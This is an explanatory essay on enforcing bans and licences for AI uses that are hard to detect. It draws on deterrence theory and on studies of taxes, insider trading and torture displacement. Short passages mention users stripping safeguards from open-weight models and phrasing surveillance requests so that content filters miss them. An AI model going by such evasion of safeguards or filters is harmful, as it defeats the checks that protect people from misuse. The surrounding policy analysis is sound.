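# Bans and licences for AI capabilities whose use is hard to detect

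## Bans, licences and the places where use can be seen

Governments restrict artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by banning something for everyone or by allowing it only to those who hold a licence. Both kinds of rule are hard to enforce when the forbidden act leaves nothing for an outsider to see. Suppose a government office issues identity cards and so holds a photograph of every adult in the country. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 forbids biometric categorisation that infers political opinions, so the office may not run a program over its photographs that sorts citizens by how they probably vote. But the office holds the photographs lawfully, owns the computers, and already runs face-matching software over the same files every night to catch people who apply twice. If a member of staff also ran the forbidden sort one night, no citizen would notice, no data would leave the building,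 and a regulator who suspected it would have no obvious place to look.

The ban may still change what happens in that office. Staff may obey it out of conscience or because they fear that a colleague will report them, or the software may never reach them because firms are not allowed to sell it. A licence with inspections might work better or worse than the ban, depending on exactly what the rule forbids and who can see what.

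### What a rule can forbid

A use ban forbids a particular application of a technology, whatever else the technology can do. In the case of the identity-card office, it forbids the sorting. A capability ban forbids making, holding or supplying a system that can do a certain thing, whatever its owner does with it. In the same case, it would forbid anyone to build, sell or keep software that can guess a person's politics from a face. An outcome ban forbids causing a specified harm by any means. Here it would forbid officials to treat citizens worse for their politics, however they had learned of them.

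This three-part division comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read the rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, Brazil, Japan and the United Kingdom. They point out that each target requires a different kind of enforcement. A tester can check a capability before a system goes on sale, but to enforce a use ban, enforcers have to learn how people behave, and an outcome ban depends on reports of harm and on liability afterwards.

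On 2 December 2026 the EU began to forbid AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The same article of law sets different conditions for suppliers and users. According to the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a supplier breaks the rule if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if the system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. A person or organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making such images. An inspector can therefore build a case against a supplier by examining a copy of the software, but a case against a user requires knowledge of what the user did and intended. In both cases, the maximum fine for a large company is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever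 is higher.

Under a licence, a government gives named parties advance permission to do something, on conditions, and forbids it to everyone else. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes licensing this way and distinguishes it from registration, in which a party files information so that the government knows who is doing what. A licensing body reviews applicants before approving them, as American regulators do with vaccines and nuclear reactors. The paper adds that the distinction is less clear in practice, since some schemes called registration involve full approval. A licence for the identity-card office might permit only face-matching to detect duplicate applications, on condition that the office keeps logs an inspector can read.

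### What lawmakers have written about detection

Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions, of which 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. They found that 56 per cent of the prohibitions provide no means of noticing a breach. Where drafters did provide for monitoring, they left it to the regulated party in more than half of the cases, and in another 30 per cent they did not specify who should do it. The remaining 14 per cent, or about eight of the 127 prohibitions, give the job to somebody else, such as the official who runs an election in Singapore or an accredited certification body in Dubai's financial free zone.

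Of 39 absolute bans, 27 include no detection mechanism, a much higher share than among bans with conditions. Schwab and colleagues attribute the difference to where the bans appear. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation, while conditional bans tend to belong to administrative regimes that already employ supervisors. Only about two fifths of capability bans come with a detection mechanism, even though the ability to test before use should give them an advantage. About a fifth of capability bans are legally binding, and no prohibition in the whole set defines the level at which a capability becomes forbidden.

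These figures describe only what the texts say. Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether anyone monitors in practice, and they left out defence and national security, where one would expect a good deal of hidden use. The lack of detection provisions is also weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, since homicide statutes do not appoint anyone to notice homicides and still work tolerably well. But a homicide leaves a body and relatives who ask questions. The identity-card office's sort leaves neither, so a drafter who models a rule for it on a criminal statute adopts a method of detection that depends on somebody complaining.

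### Four questions about detection

"Hard to detect" covers several different difficulties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A person can break a law without anyone else noticing, as when a driver runs a red light on an empty road at three in the morning.

Even when people can tell that a capability has been used, they may not be able to trace the use to a person. Similarly, a woman who finds a fresh dent in her parked car and no note on the windscreen knows that something happened, but not who did it.

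An observer may see a violation and be unable to tell it from lawful conduct. If a householder pays a builder in cash, a neighbour who watches the payment sees the same thing whether the builder declares the income or hides it.

Discovery can take years. For example, a university may not find out that a graduate copied his thesis until fifteen years later, when he has already built a career on it.

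The first two questions together give the detection probability, which is the chance that somebody notices a given violation and traces it to the person responsible. The standard theory of deterrence multiplies this probability by the penalty. If observers notice one violation in five and can trace half of those, the detection probability is one in ten. The third question concerns distinguishability, which is how well an observer who sees a use can tell whether it is forbidden or permitted. Distinguishability can be very low even when every use is visible. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of a user who asks an AI model for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. The user might be a criminal or a security professional hired by the network's owner.

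Anderljung and Hazell propose to judge a safeguard partly by the ratio of the chance that it flags a misuse to the chance that it flags a lawful use. Even when this ratio is high, most flags can be wrong if misuse is rare. Suppose one request in a thousand is forbidden, and a filter flags 90 per cent of forbidden requests and 5 per cent of lawful ones, a ratio of 18 to 1. In a million requests, the filter flags 900 forbidden ones and 49,950 lawful ones, so about 98 per cent of its flags are wrong.

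Vague laws also make it harder to tell banned uses of AI from permitted ones, however closely regulators monitor them. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, expected regulators to have great difficulty deciding whether a system counts as "manipulative" or "exploitative" under the EU's draft rules.

Detection does not guarantee a penalty either. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a public database, where anyone can see which sponsors have not done so. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 per cent of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Fines could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

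### Five stages at which someone can look

Several people handle an AI system, in several places, before it harms anyone. Anderljung and Hazell describe this as a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor obtains the capabilities, the misuse causes harm by some route, and others respond. To see what goes on, it helps to divide the chain into smaller steps, because different people are present at different steps.

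| Stage | What there is to see | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Data collection, training, tests | The developer's staff; a regulator with powers of inspection |
| Acquiring | Contracts, invoices, downloads | The supplier; auditors; journalists who ask for records |
| Running | Requests, logs, load on the machines | Insiders; the supplier, if the system runs on its computers |
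| Output | A list, an image, a report | Insiders and recipients; sometimes a court |
| Harm | A refusal, an arrest, a humiliating picture | The victim; journalists; a regulator who receives complaints |

Regulators have recently gained powers at the making stage. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. The unit that evaluates them has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The power to inspect also helps only with systems the regulator knows about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that arises when a company uses a model only in-house. Regulators need facts about the model's training and capabilities to show that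 the law covers the company, but they have no authority to demand those facts until they have shown that it does.

Outsiders can sometimes observe the computing power that very large models need, but inspecting data centres would not reveal the use of a small model on a laptop. Anderljung and Hazell recount how, in 2021, two researchers reversed the toxicity setting of a drug-discovery program that they had built from public data and software. In a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the program produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons.

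A capability ban also has to deal with systems that already exist, and an outsider has to confirm that they are gone. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of court orders against AI systems, observes that a firm can copy a model's files quickly and that further training can make the model's descendants hard to recognise. An order to destroy a model therefore relies on the firm's own sworn statement that it has complied. Banning possession instead of use does not always make violations easier to detect.

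Acquiring a capability usually leaves records, but those records may not be public. Whittlestone and Clarke, citing 2020 reporting by the journalist Kashmir Hill, describe how the company Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from websites and built a search engine for faces. It licensed the search engine to more than 600 law enforcement agencies without public scrutiny or the knowledge of the people in the photographs.

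When someone runs a model, whether others can see that use depends almost entirely on whose computers it runs on. A hosted model runs on its supplier's machines, so every request passes through the supplier, who can log it, screen inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's numerical parameters (its "weights") and run the model on suitable hardware. Once users have the file, the supplier cannot see what they do with it, and they can often remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could do this by deleting a few lines of code.

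Even the supplier of a hosted model cannot always tell what it is being used for. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) warns that people who want help with surveillance may phrase their requests as neutral questions about infrastructure, code or data analysis, which filters trained on openly harmful language may miss. It adds that the EU's bans apply to deployed surveillance systems and may not cover the know-how that makes such systems cheaper to build. If the identity-card office asked a hosted model to write its sorting program, the supplier might see only an ordinary data-processing request, and providing the help might not break any rule.

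Law has traditionally relied on the output and harm stages, and this works well for some uses of AI. The woman in a fake sexual image may see it or hear about it. But a citizen whom the identity-card office has marked as an opposition voter will probably never find out, so he won't suspect the mark if a permit is delayed a year later. Even a victim who does find out has little legal recourse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives citizens no right to sue under it and leaves supervision and enforcement almost entirely to public authorities. Those authorities often lack evidence too. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) attributes much of the weakness of AI enforcement to this lack, because regulators can seldom run their own test data through a model and study its answers.

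### What a ban and a licence require

To enforce a ban by catching offenders, officials need to be able to detect the banned activity. Any trace of it is enough, because every instance is a violation. Under a licence, some people do the same thing lawfully, so a trace proves little by itself. Officials have to identify the people who act without permission or go beyond the permission they have. Licence-holders may keep logs and admit inspectors, which makes their activity easier to see. This does not directly expose unlicensed users, and licensing gives them lawful users to hide among.

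Bans and licences can also work without anyone seeing the use. An analyst in the identity-card office may refuse to run the sort because she thinks it shameful, or because her colleagues would. A court may refuse to hear evidence that came from it. The finance ministry may bar the office from buying the software, or the law may stop firms from making and selling it. Where inspection fails, the value of a ban depends on how strong these other checks are, and the case for a licence depends on whether conditional permission would strengthen them more than a ban would.

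## How the chance of being caught shapes the effect of a ban

The usual way to work out whether a penalty deters comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as an ordinary choice in which a person weighs the gain against the risk. He thought such a theory would not need special accounts of psychological defects or inherited traits.

Someone who breaks a rule gains g and, with probability p, is caught and pays a penalty s, where g and s are both amounts of money. His average gain is (1 − p) × g + p × (g − s), which simplifies to g − p × s, so he breaks the rule when g is greater than p × s. Becker's full version uses utility instead of money, to allow for people who fear a small chance of ruin more than its average cost would suggest, and for people who enjoy a gamble.

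Policing is expensive, while a legislature can raise a fine at almost no cost. If deterrence depends only on p × s, the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, a government can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them heavily. A one-in-two chance of losing €2,000 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing €100,000 both carry an expected loss of €1,000. Durlauf and Nagin hold this product constant when they compare the two policies, so any difference in deterrence must come from how people respond to certainty and severity.

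### Why a larger penalty cannot replace detection

Heavy penalties do not make a ban effective when almost nobody can detect the banned use of AI. Suppose a company gains €100,000 from a forbidden use and has a one in ten thousand chance of being caught. The penalty would have to be at least €1 billion to deter it, and if there were no chance of detection, no penalty would. The top fine under the EU's AI Act, 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, reaches €1 billion only for companies with a turnover above about €14 billion. Once a fine takes everything an offender owns, a larger one adds no deterrence, and a fine on a public body such as the identity-card office would only move money between public accounts.

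Very heavy penalties also make it less likely that anyone will impose them. Jurors who think a sentence far too harsh may acquit, and officials may decline to act, as American officials did with sponsors who failed to report clinical trials. A legislature that uses its harshest penalty for a minor offence cannot punish a worse one more severely. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, argued for grading penalties for this reason. If running the forbidden sort carried the same sentence as using the list to arrest people, an official who had already run the sort would have no legal reason to avoid making the arrests.

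Punishing lawful users by mistake weakens the threat further. Where observers cannot easily tell forbidden uses from permitted ones, the authorities will punish some innocent people, and someone deciding whether to break the rule compares the risk of punishment for breaking it with the risk for obeying it. If offenders face a 2 per cent chance of punishment and lawful users a 1 per cent chance, breaking the rule adds only one percentage point to the risk. A larger penalty then deters lawful users as well as offenders.

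Studies of actual offenders also give little support to a policy of rare, heavy punishment. Nagin's review of this research, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He puts most weight on five studies. In a randomised trial of ways to collect court-ordered fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail led many people to pay. California's "three strikes" law threatens people who have two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower than those of a comparable group with one such conviction. Nagin adds that so much imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. The other three studies found no convincing effect. One examined longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, and two examined the harsher punishment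 that young people face when they become legal adults.

Nagin infers that a short sentence deters a good deal more than no sentence, while adding years to a long sentence deters little or no further crime. He suggests that arrest may already damage an offender's standing with family, friends and employers, regardless of what the court does. But one of the five studies gives some reason to doubt that raising people's sense of risk deters them. Young men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.

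The speed of punishment may matter too. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important for deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because it is hard to measure and because someone who expects prison may sensibly prefer to serve the sentence sooner. If Tyler is right, the penalty for a hidden use of AI that comes to light ten years later will deter less than its severity suggests.

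Most of this evidence concerns street crime and prison. A company that pays lawyers to estimate its exposure may respond more to the size of a fine than a car thief does to the length of a sentence. But those lawyers can also factor in the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in ten thousand, even a €35 million fine has an expected cost of only €3,500.

### What remains when nobody can see the use

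A person may hold back for reasons other than fear of a penalty. He may have to spend money or effort to get the forbidden capability, which is a cost of acquisition, c. He may also feel ashamed, or lose the respect of colleagues who know what he did, which is a norm cost, n. If we include both, he uses the capability when

g − c − n > p × s

Disgrace that follows only from getting caught belongs in s. The norm cost covers what he pays whether or not the authorities find out.

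When p = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so use occurs whenever g is greater than c + n. A government can still reduce the gain, for instance by keeping courts from relying on the results. It can also raise the cost of acquisition, for example through purchasing rules that keep the tool out of public offices, or try to strengthen the norm.

Take an investigator who would gain 100 from a forbidden search and faces a 2 per cent chance of a penalty of 1,000.

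| What stands in his way | g − c − n | p × s | Does he run the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty only | 100 | 20 | Yes |
| The penalty, a norm cost of 30 and an acquisition cost of 20 | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| The same, and evidence exclusion that cuts the gain by 48 | 2 | 20 | No |
| The penalty and evidence exclusion, without the other two costs | 52 | 20 | Yes |
| All of these costs, but no chance of detection | 2 | 0 | Yes |

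Evidence exclusion stops him only in combination with the other costs. A legislature would have to raise the penalty from 1,000 to 5,000 to get the same result from the penalty alone. The last row shows that a small chance of detection can make a large difference once other measures have removed most of the gain.

People differ in what they stand to gain, so a ban that fails to stop this investigator may stop others. If gains were spread evenly from 0 to 200 across a population, an expected penalty of 20 would deter 10 per cent of people. Adding norm and acquisition costs totalling 50 would raise that share to 35 per cent. If the chance of detection fell to zero, those costs alone would still deter 25 per cent.

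### Why Danish taxpayers declare their wages

A tax office that audits few people may still be almost certain to catch one particular kind of cheating. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, ran an experiment on more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. They picked half at random for a thorough audit and left the other half unaudited. The following year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people from both halves.

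The audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, and almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax office. The threatening letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost nothing to correct.

An employee who leaves part of her wages off her return contradicts a figure the tax office already holds, so p is close to one for her even if no inspector ever visits. For a plumber who takes cash, p is lower because the tax office has no such figure. Comparing kinds of income gives weaker evidence than the effect of the letters, because Kleven and colleagues assigned audits and letters at random but not kinds of income, and people inclined to cheat may prefer work that pays in cash. Still, the gap is very large, and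 the study's title suggests that many taxpayers who look honest may have no opportunity to cheat.

An AI regulator could look for a party that, like the employer, has records of the activity and little reason to help hide it. The supplier of a hosted model comes closest, although a request to a model is harder to check than a wage. An official who runs an open-weight model on the office's own machines is like the plumber, because no outside party has records of the use.

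### Insider-trading laws with and without prosecutions

Insider trading, in which people use confidential knowledge of a company to trade its shares, is also hard to detect, because the forbidden trade looks like any other. Many countries banned it and then prosecuted nobody for years. The economists Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk could therefore separate the effect of a ban from the effect of enforcing it.

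The Economist's *The cost of inequity* (2000) reported the first results of a study that the economists Bhattacharya and Daouk published in 2002. During the 1990s the number of stock markets with a ban on insider trading rose from 34 out of 79 to 87 out of 103, but by 1998 only 38 countries had ever prosecuted anyone for it. Bhattacharya and Daouk compared the dates of bans and first prosecutions with the cost of equity, which is the return that shareholders demand for holding a company's shares. Shareholders should demand more if they fear that insiders will outwit them. After allowing for other differences, such as how easily investors could trade shares in each market, the economists found that having a ban made no difference to the cost of equity, but that it was about 5 per cent lower in countries that enforced the ban.

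Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009), in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law*, studied the effect of an unenforced ban. They used monthly share returns from 55 countries between 1969 and 1998, and the years in which each country passed its law and first prosecuted someone. The gap was often long. The United States passed its law in 1934 and first prosecuted someone in 1961, Malaysia waited from 1973 to 1996, and Mexico had prosecuted nobody under its 1975 law by the end of 1998. They assumed that investors expect enforcement when a law is new but quickly lose faith, so they counted a law without a prosecution as 37 per cent enforced after one year and 5 per cent after three. They also allowed for the possibility that market conditions or a country's institutions had led to the law.

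An unenforced law had no clear effect on the cost of equity in developed countries, but in emerging markets the cost rose. The cost fell in both groups once a country had prosecuted someone.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The estimate for emerging markets is about 2.7 percentage points of extra return a month, which is more than the average monthly return of nearly every market in the sample. Bhattacharya and Daouk found a similar pattern when they sorted countries by corruption or by controls on foreign capital, but no significant pattern when they sorted by trust, the protection of small shareholders or the share of foreign investors. They also acknowledge that a lack of prosecutions can reflect weak enforcement or its opposite, since a feared regulator might deter everyone from offending.

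### When only the honest comply

To explain how a good law can do harm, Bhattacharya and Daouk use the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by breaking a rule whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both obeyed. The payoffs might look like this, with A's first in each pair:

| | B obeys | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the rule | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

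A and B each get 1 if there is no law and both break the rule, and 3 if the law is enforced and both obey. If the law exists but nobody enforces it, A may still obey because A obeys laws anyway. B then breaks it and gets 4, while A gets 0, which is less than A got without a law. Bhattacharya and Daouk compare this to a gun law that leaves only outlaws armed.

The argument holds only if some people comply without enforcement and the forbidden act protects whoever commits it as well as harming others. A gun, for example, protects its owner and endangers other people. Pollution harms the neighbours without protecting the polluter, so a factory that obeys an unenforced pollution law does not expose itself to more smoke from the factory next door. Bhattacharya and Daouk say their result does not apply to such laws.

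The people who ignore the law may also trade on better information than before. Without a ban, insiders in the model trade on rough information, because competition leaves them too little profit to pay for anything better. When the law-abiding insiders stop trading, the rest find it worth paying for perfect information. Suppose there is one insider for every four ordinary traders, each insider's rough tip is right 60 per cent of the time, and a share turns out to be worth either 1 or −1. Companies then sell their shares at a discount of 0.04. If an unenforced ban drives out half of the insiders and the other half buy perfect information, the discount rises to 0.11. The ban helps companies only if fewer than one insider in six ignores it, which may be why the harm appeared in countries where more people break such laws.

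The argument applies only partly to rival AI developers. Suppose a government forbids developers to use their models to design more capable successors, but cannot check whether they comply. If each developer mainly fears falling behind, the prisoner's dilemma fits well, because the forbidden method protects whoever uses it and a company that obeys lets a less scrupulous rival get ahead. If developers mainly fear an accident that would hurt everyone, the ban works more like a pollution law. A company gains no safety by running the same risk as its rival, and each company that complies removes one source of danger. Real developers probably have both fears.

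It is also unclear whether the remaining violators would go further, as the insiders do. A company that breaks the rule alone might do so because it could gain more, but a comfortable lead would also give it time to slow down and test its models. Bhattacharya and Daouk also measured harm to companies that issue shares, and did not claim that society as a whole was worse off. Their work is a good reason to be wary of unenforced bans on capabilities that give a competitive advantage, but it is not an argument against the ban on the identity-card office's sort, because an office that obeys loses nothing if another cheats.

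### Hiding and displacement

So far p has been fixed, but users can spend money to lower it. If we ignore norm and acquisition costs, a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 1,000 gives the investigator an expected penalty of 100, which is just enough to stop him if he would gain 100. If he can cut the chance to 2 per cent by deleting his logs at a cost of 15, his expected loss falls to 35, and he goes ahead. With a penalty of 100, his expected loss would have been 10, and he would not have spent 15 to reduce it. Multiplying the penalty by ten therefore raises his expected loss from 10 to 35 and gives him a reason to destroy the evidence.

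Displacement is a switch to a form, place or supplier that the rule or its enforcers do not reach. The identity-card office might replace its sorting program with an innocent-looking database query, run the program on a machine outside the building, or hire a contractor abroad. Some people will give up instead, because the substitute usually costs more or works less well. An inspector who sees violations fall from 100 to 40 cannot tell from the count alone how many of the other 60 stopped and how many are now hidden.

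The political scientist Darius Rejali has studied displacement in torture, which international law bans. *Torture and Democracy* (Rejali, 2008) traces individual techniques over two centuries, often by mapping survivors' accounts by date and place. Methods that scar, such as leg clamps, declined, while methods that leave few marks spread. Rejali estimates that about nine countries used electric torture before 1960 and that the number doubled every decade afterwards. He attributes the shift to monitoring. Human rights organisations and journalists had begun to watch, governments wanted foreign aid, and an allegation of torture is less credible when the prisoner has no marks to show. *Modern Torture as a Civic Marker* (Rejali, 2002) quotes an officer who stopped a beating because "it will leave scars and we will get complaints from Amnesty International".

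Some of the growth in electric torture may reflect better records, since the monitors who gave torturers a reason to hide also recorded more of what torturers did. Better records cannot explain why leg clamps disappeared, though. Techniques also spread because people learn them. Rejali himself traces one electrical method from French Vietnam in 1931 to the Gestapo, and describes soldiers who brought what they had learned in war into police work at home. His best evidence that monitoring mattered is that when it collapsed in the former communist bloc, torturers there went back to methods that leave scars.

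Courts may have mattered as much as human rights monitors. *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, notes that, by Rejali's own account, police in the United States, Britain and France developed such methods between 1920 and the middle of the century, as courts began to reject coerced confessions. Courtenay Conrad, Daniel Hill and Will Moore (2018) associate powerful courts with more torture that leaves no scars. They associate contested elections with more torture that leaves scars, because the victims are often people whom voters fear. This changes Rejali's explanation but doesn't overturn it, since in both versions torturers hide from whoever can punish them. It also exposes a weakness in excluding coerced confessions, because a judge can throw one out only if there is evidence of how the police obtained it.

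The change in methods also does not prove that monitoring failed. Rejali says that outside pressure has sometimes ended torture, and nobody has a reliable count of how much there was before and after. Doctors also learned to recognise injuries that other people miss. Torturers killed some of these doctors, which Rejali takes as a sign that the doctors were finding something. The doctors had help that an inspector at the identity-card office would not have, because a torture victim knows what happened and can tell a doctor where to look.

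## Whether a ban or a licence is easier to police

A licence lets a government permit the valuable uses of a technology and forbid the rest, but it may be harder to enforce than a ban. Some American states and towns prohibit the sale of alcohol on Sundays. A special tax on Sunday sales would be more flexible, because people who badly wanted a bottle could pay extra for it. But a shopkeeper could record Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through the books to catch it. Under the ban, the inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open, and any neighbour can do the same.

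*A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) tries to explain why governments so often limit or forbid an activity when economists would tax it. It argues that a blunt rule can work better than a finer one if violations are easier to detect. Hunting laws close whole seasons, so wardens don't have to count each hunter's catch. Some countries forbid banks to lend to their own owners, although some of those loans would be sound. Ordinary people can also help enforce blunt rules. A neighbour can see that a building site breaks the zoning law, but not whether the builder has paid a fee for the nuisance.

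### What it costs to find a violation

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, an enforcer gains A from proving a violation, perhaps because it helps his career or removes a competitor. Proving it in court costs him c. Finding a violation of a ban costs nothing, while finding someone who has not paid a tax costs K. He therefore enforces a ban if A is greater than c, and a tax only if A is greater than K + c.

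Suppose that proof costs 4 and finding an unpaid tax costs 8. If the enforcer gains less than 4 from a conviction, he enforces neither rule. If he gains between 4 and 12, he enforces only the ban. If he gains more than 12, he can enforce either.

Suppose a quarter of firms gain 100 from a polluting activity, the rest gain 20, and each firm that pollutes does 60 of harm to other people. If all of them pollute, the average net loss is 20 per firm. A ban that stops them all reduces this to 0. A tax of 60 stops only the firms that gain 20, which leaves an average net benefit of 10 per firm. The tax is therefore best if somebody will enforce it. In the middle range nobody will, so the ban is better because all the firms would pollute without paying the tax.

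A licence has the same weakness as the tax, because a violation means acting without the right permission or beyond its terms. Glaeser and Shleifer considered requiring firms to display their licences, but objected that firms can forge licences and bribe inspectors, and that a neighbour can't tell whether a factory is producing more than its licence allows.

But the ban in this model is cheap to enforce only because the shop is on the street, where an enforcer can see it. If the banned activity is hidden, he has to pay to find violations, just as he does under a licence. At the identity-card office, he would have to search the same computers under either rule, so the ban would lose most of its advantage.

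### The case for a price

*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) makes the general argument for taxes over fixed limits. Glaeser and Shleifer had cited a 1997 version as an example of economists' usual view. A government seldom knows what it would cost a firm to cut back a harmful activity, but the firm does. If the firm has to pay for the harm it causes, it will cut back wherever that is cheaper than paying. A fixed limit works like a tax of zero up to the limit and a ruinous tax beyond it, which rarely matches the actual harm. Kaplow and Shavell add that taxes are still better when the harm is uncertain, because the government can charge for the expected harm.

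Kaplow and Shavell explain what is lost under a ban, which in the example above is the benefit of 10 from the firms that should have stayed open. But their argument doesn't rebut Glaeser and Shleifer's, because they set administrative costs aside and assume that the government can observe how much harmful activity each firm carries out. The government can't observe this when the use of AI is hidden.

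In *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), Becker, Murphy and Grossman answered Glaeser and Shleifer directly. Using illegal drugs as their main example, they pointed out that police spend a great deal to find forbidden production and producers spend money to hide it. Studies suggest that when drug prices rise by 10 per cent, people buy only about 5 per cent less. Total spending on drugs therefore rises by about 4.5 per cent, and in a competitive market that money pays for more smuggling and concealment. By raising prices, a stricter ban can reduce drug use while increasing the money that goes into the drug trade.

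Becker and colleagues then compare the ban with a tax on legal sales. Suppose a drug costs 10 to supply legally, and the threat of punishment raises the cost of supplying it illegally to 30. With a tax of 19, legal sellers can charge 29 and take the illegal sellers' customers. The police must still be able to punish anyone who sells without paying the tax, but few people will try to, whereas under a ban the police have to pursue every seller. The argument assumes that few people avoid a drug just because it is illegal, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is unclear.

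A licence, like a tax, can draw users away from illegal suppliers if it costs less than evasion. A university laboratory that needs a restricted AI model would probably rather apply for access than run a stolen copy. But a licensing body, unlike a tax collector, refuses some applicants however much they offer to pay. Those applicants still have a reason to go to an illegal supplier, and they may be the ones the government most wants to stop.

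### How lawful users give cover

Licensed users also make unlawful use harder to recognise, an effect called masking. Suppose that 1,000 people use a system under licence and 100 break its terms. Inspectors observe 10 per cent of all use, so they see 10 violators and 90 lawful users. Their check catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful use. On average, it flags 9 violators and 4.5 lawful users, so two in three flags are correct.

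If only 10 of the 1,000 users break the terms, the inspectors see on average 1 violator and 99 lawful users. The check then produces an average of 0.9 correct flags and 4.95 wrong ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flags are right.

The odds that a flag is right equal the ratio of violators to lawful users, multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which the check flags each group. The check flags 90% of violators and 5% of lawful users, so the second ratio is 18. If 100 of 1,000 users are violators, the odds are 1/9 × 18, or 2 to 1. If only 10 are, the odds are 1/99 × 18, or about 0.18 to 1. Observing more use would produce more flags but would not make each flag more reliable.

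If the government banned the system completely and the 900 lawful users stopped, inspectors who observed 10 per cent of the remaining use would see 10 people. All of them would be violators, so the inspectors would not need the check.

A ban has this advantage only if it leaves nothing similar lawful. The identity-card office is still allowed to run its face-matching software, so an inspector who sees the machines at work has the same difficulty as one who polices a licence. A capability ban would make banned use harder to disguise, because the office would have no lawful reason to keep software that guesses a person's politics.

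### A permit for each act

A driving licence covers a person, so a police officer who checks it can't tell whether the driver is on the way to a burglary. By contrast, hunters in many places must attach a numbered tag to each deer they kill. A warden who finds an untagged deer has found a violation, however many lawful hunters are in the woods.

A permit tied to each act removes the masking problem if people can't forge it, reuse it or move it to another act. Even then, small error rates matter. If lawful users mislay 1 per cent of their permits and violators never have one, the inspectors in the example with 10 violators would see, on average, 1 violator and 0.99 lawful users without a permit. Only about half of their suspicions would be right, unless they could look up the missing permits in a central register.

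For the identity-card office, the regulator could require a numbered order for every job that staff run on the photographs. The order would include the program's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector could then compare the orders with a log that staff can't edit, and any job without a matching order would be a violation. This would not help the inspector find a job that someone ran at home on a copy of the photographs.

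### What a licence gives an inspector

Licensing also helps enforcement. Suppose compulsory logs raise the share of licensed use that inspectors observe from 10 to 30 per cent, while unlicensed use remains as hard to see. The table compares the results for 100 violators and 900 lawful users, with the same check.

| Rule | Violators caught | Lawful users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban; lawful users stop | 10 | 0 |
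| Licence without logs | 9 | 4.5 |
| Licence with logs; all violators hold licences | 27 | 13.5 |
| Licence with logs; no violators hold licences | 9 | 13.5 |

On these figures, if officials can investigate every flag, they will catch more violators under the licence with logs than under the ban when at least about 6 of the 100 violators hold licences. But if they have time for only 10 investigations, they will catch 10 violators under the ban and about 7 under the licence, even if all the violators hold licences.

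The table also assumes that the same 100 people would break either rule. Some of the 900 lawful users might keep using the capability under a ban, as the drug example suggests. If one in ten did, there would be 190 violators, and inspectors would catch 19 and miss 171. Under a licence with logs, inspectors would miss 73 of the 100 violators if all of them held licences, and 91 if none did.

A licence-holder also has more to lose than an outsider, who risks only a fine. The possible loss of the licence adds to the deterrent, and a regulator can usually withdraw a licence on weaker evidence than a criminal court would need. If the fine is 100 and the licence is worth 900 to its holder, a 10 per cent chance of losing both has an expected cost of 100, compared with 10 for the same chance of the fine alone.

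Licence-holders may also report outsiders, because they pay for compliance and lose business to competitors who don't comply. Glaeser and Shleifer describe competitors enforcing hunting and fishing rules for much the same reason. To make up for what the check misses in the table, licence-holders' reports would only have to raise the share of outsiders' use that inspectors observe from 10 to just over 11 per cent. But licence-holders can only report use they know about. A taxi driver can recognise an unlicensed cab at the station, but a licensed AI company may not know what a rival runs on its own computers.

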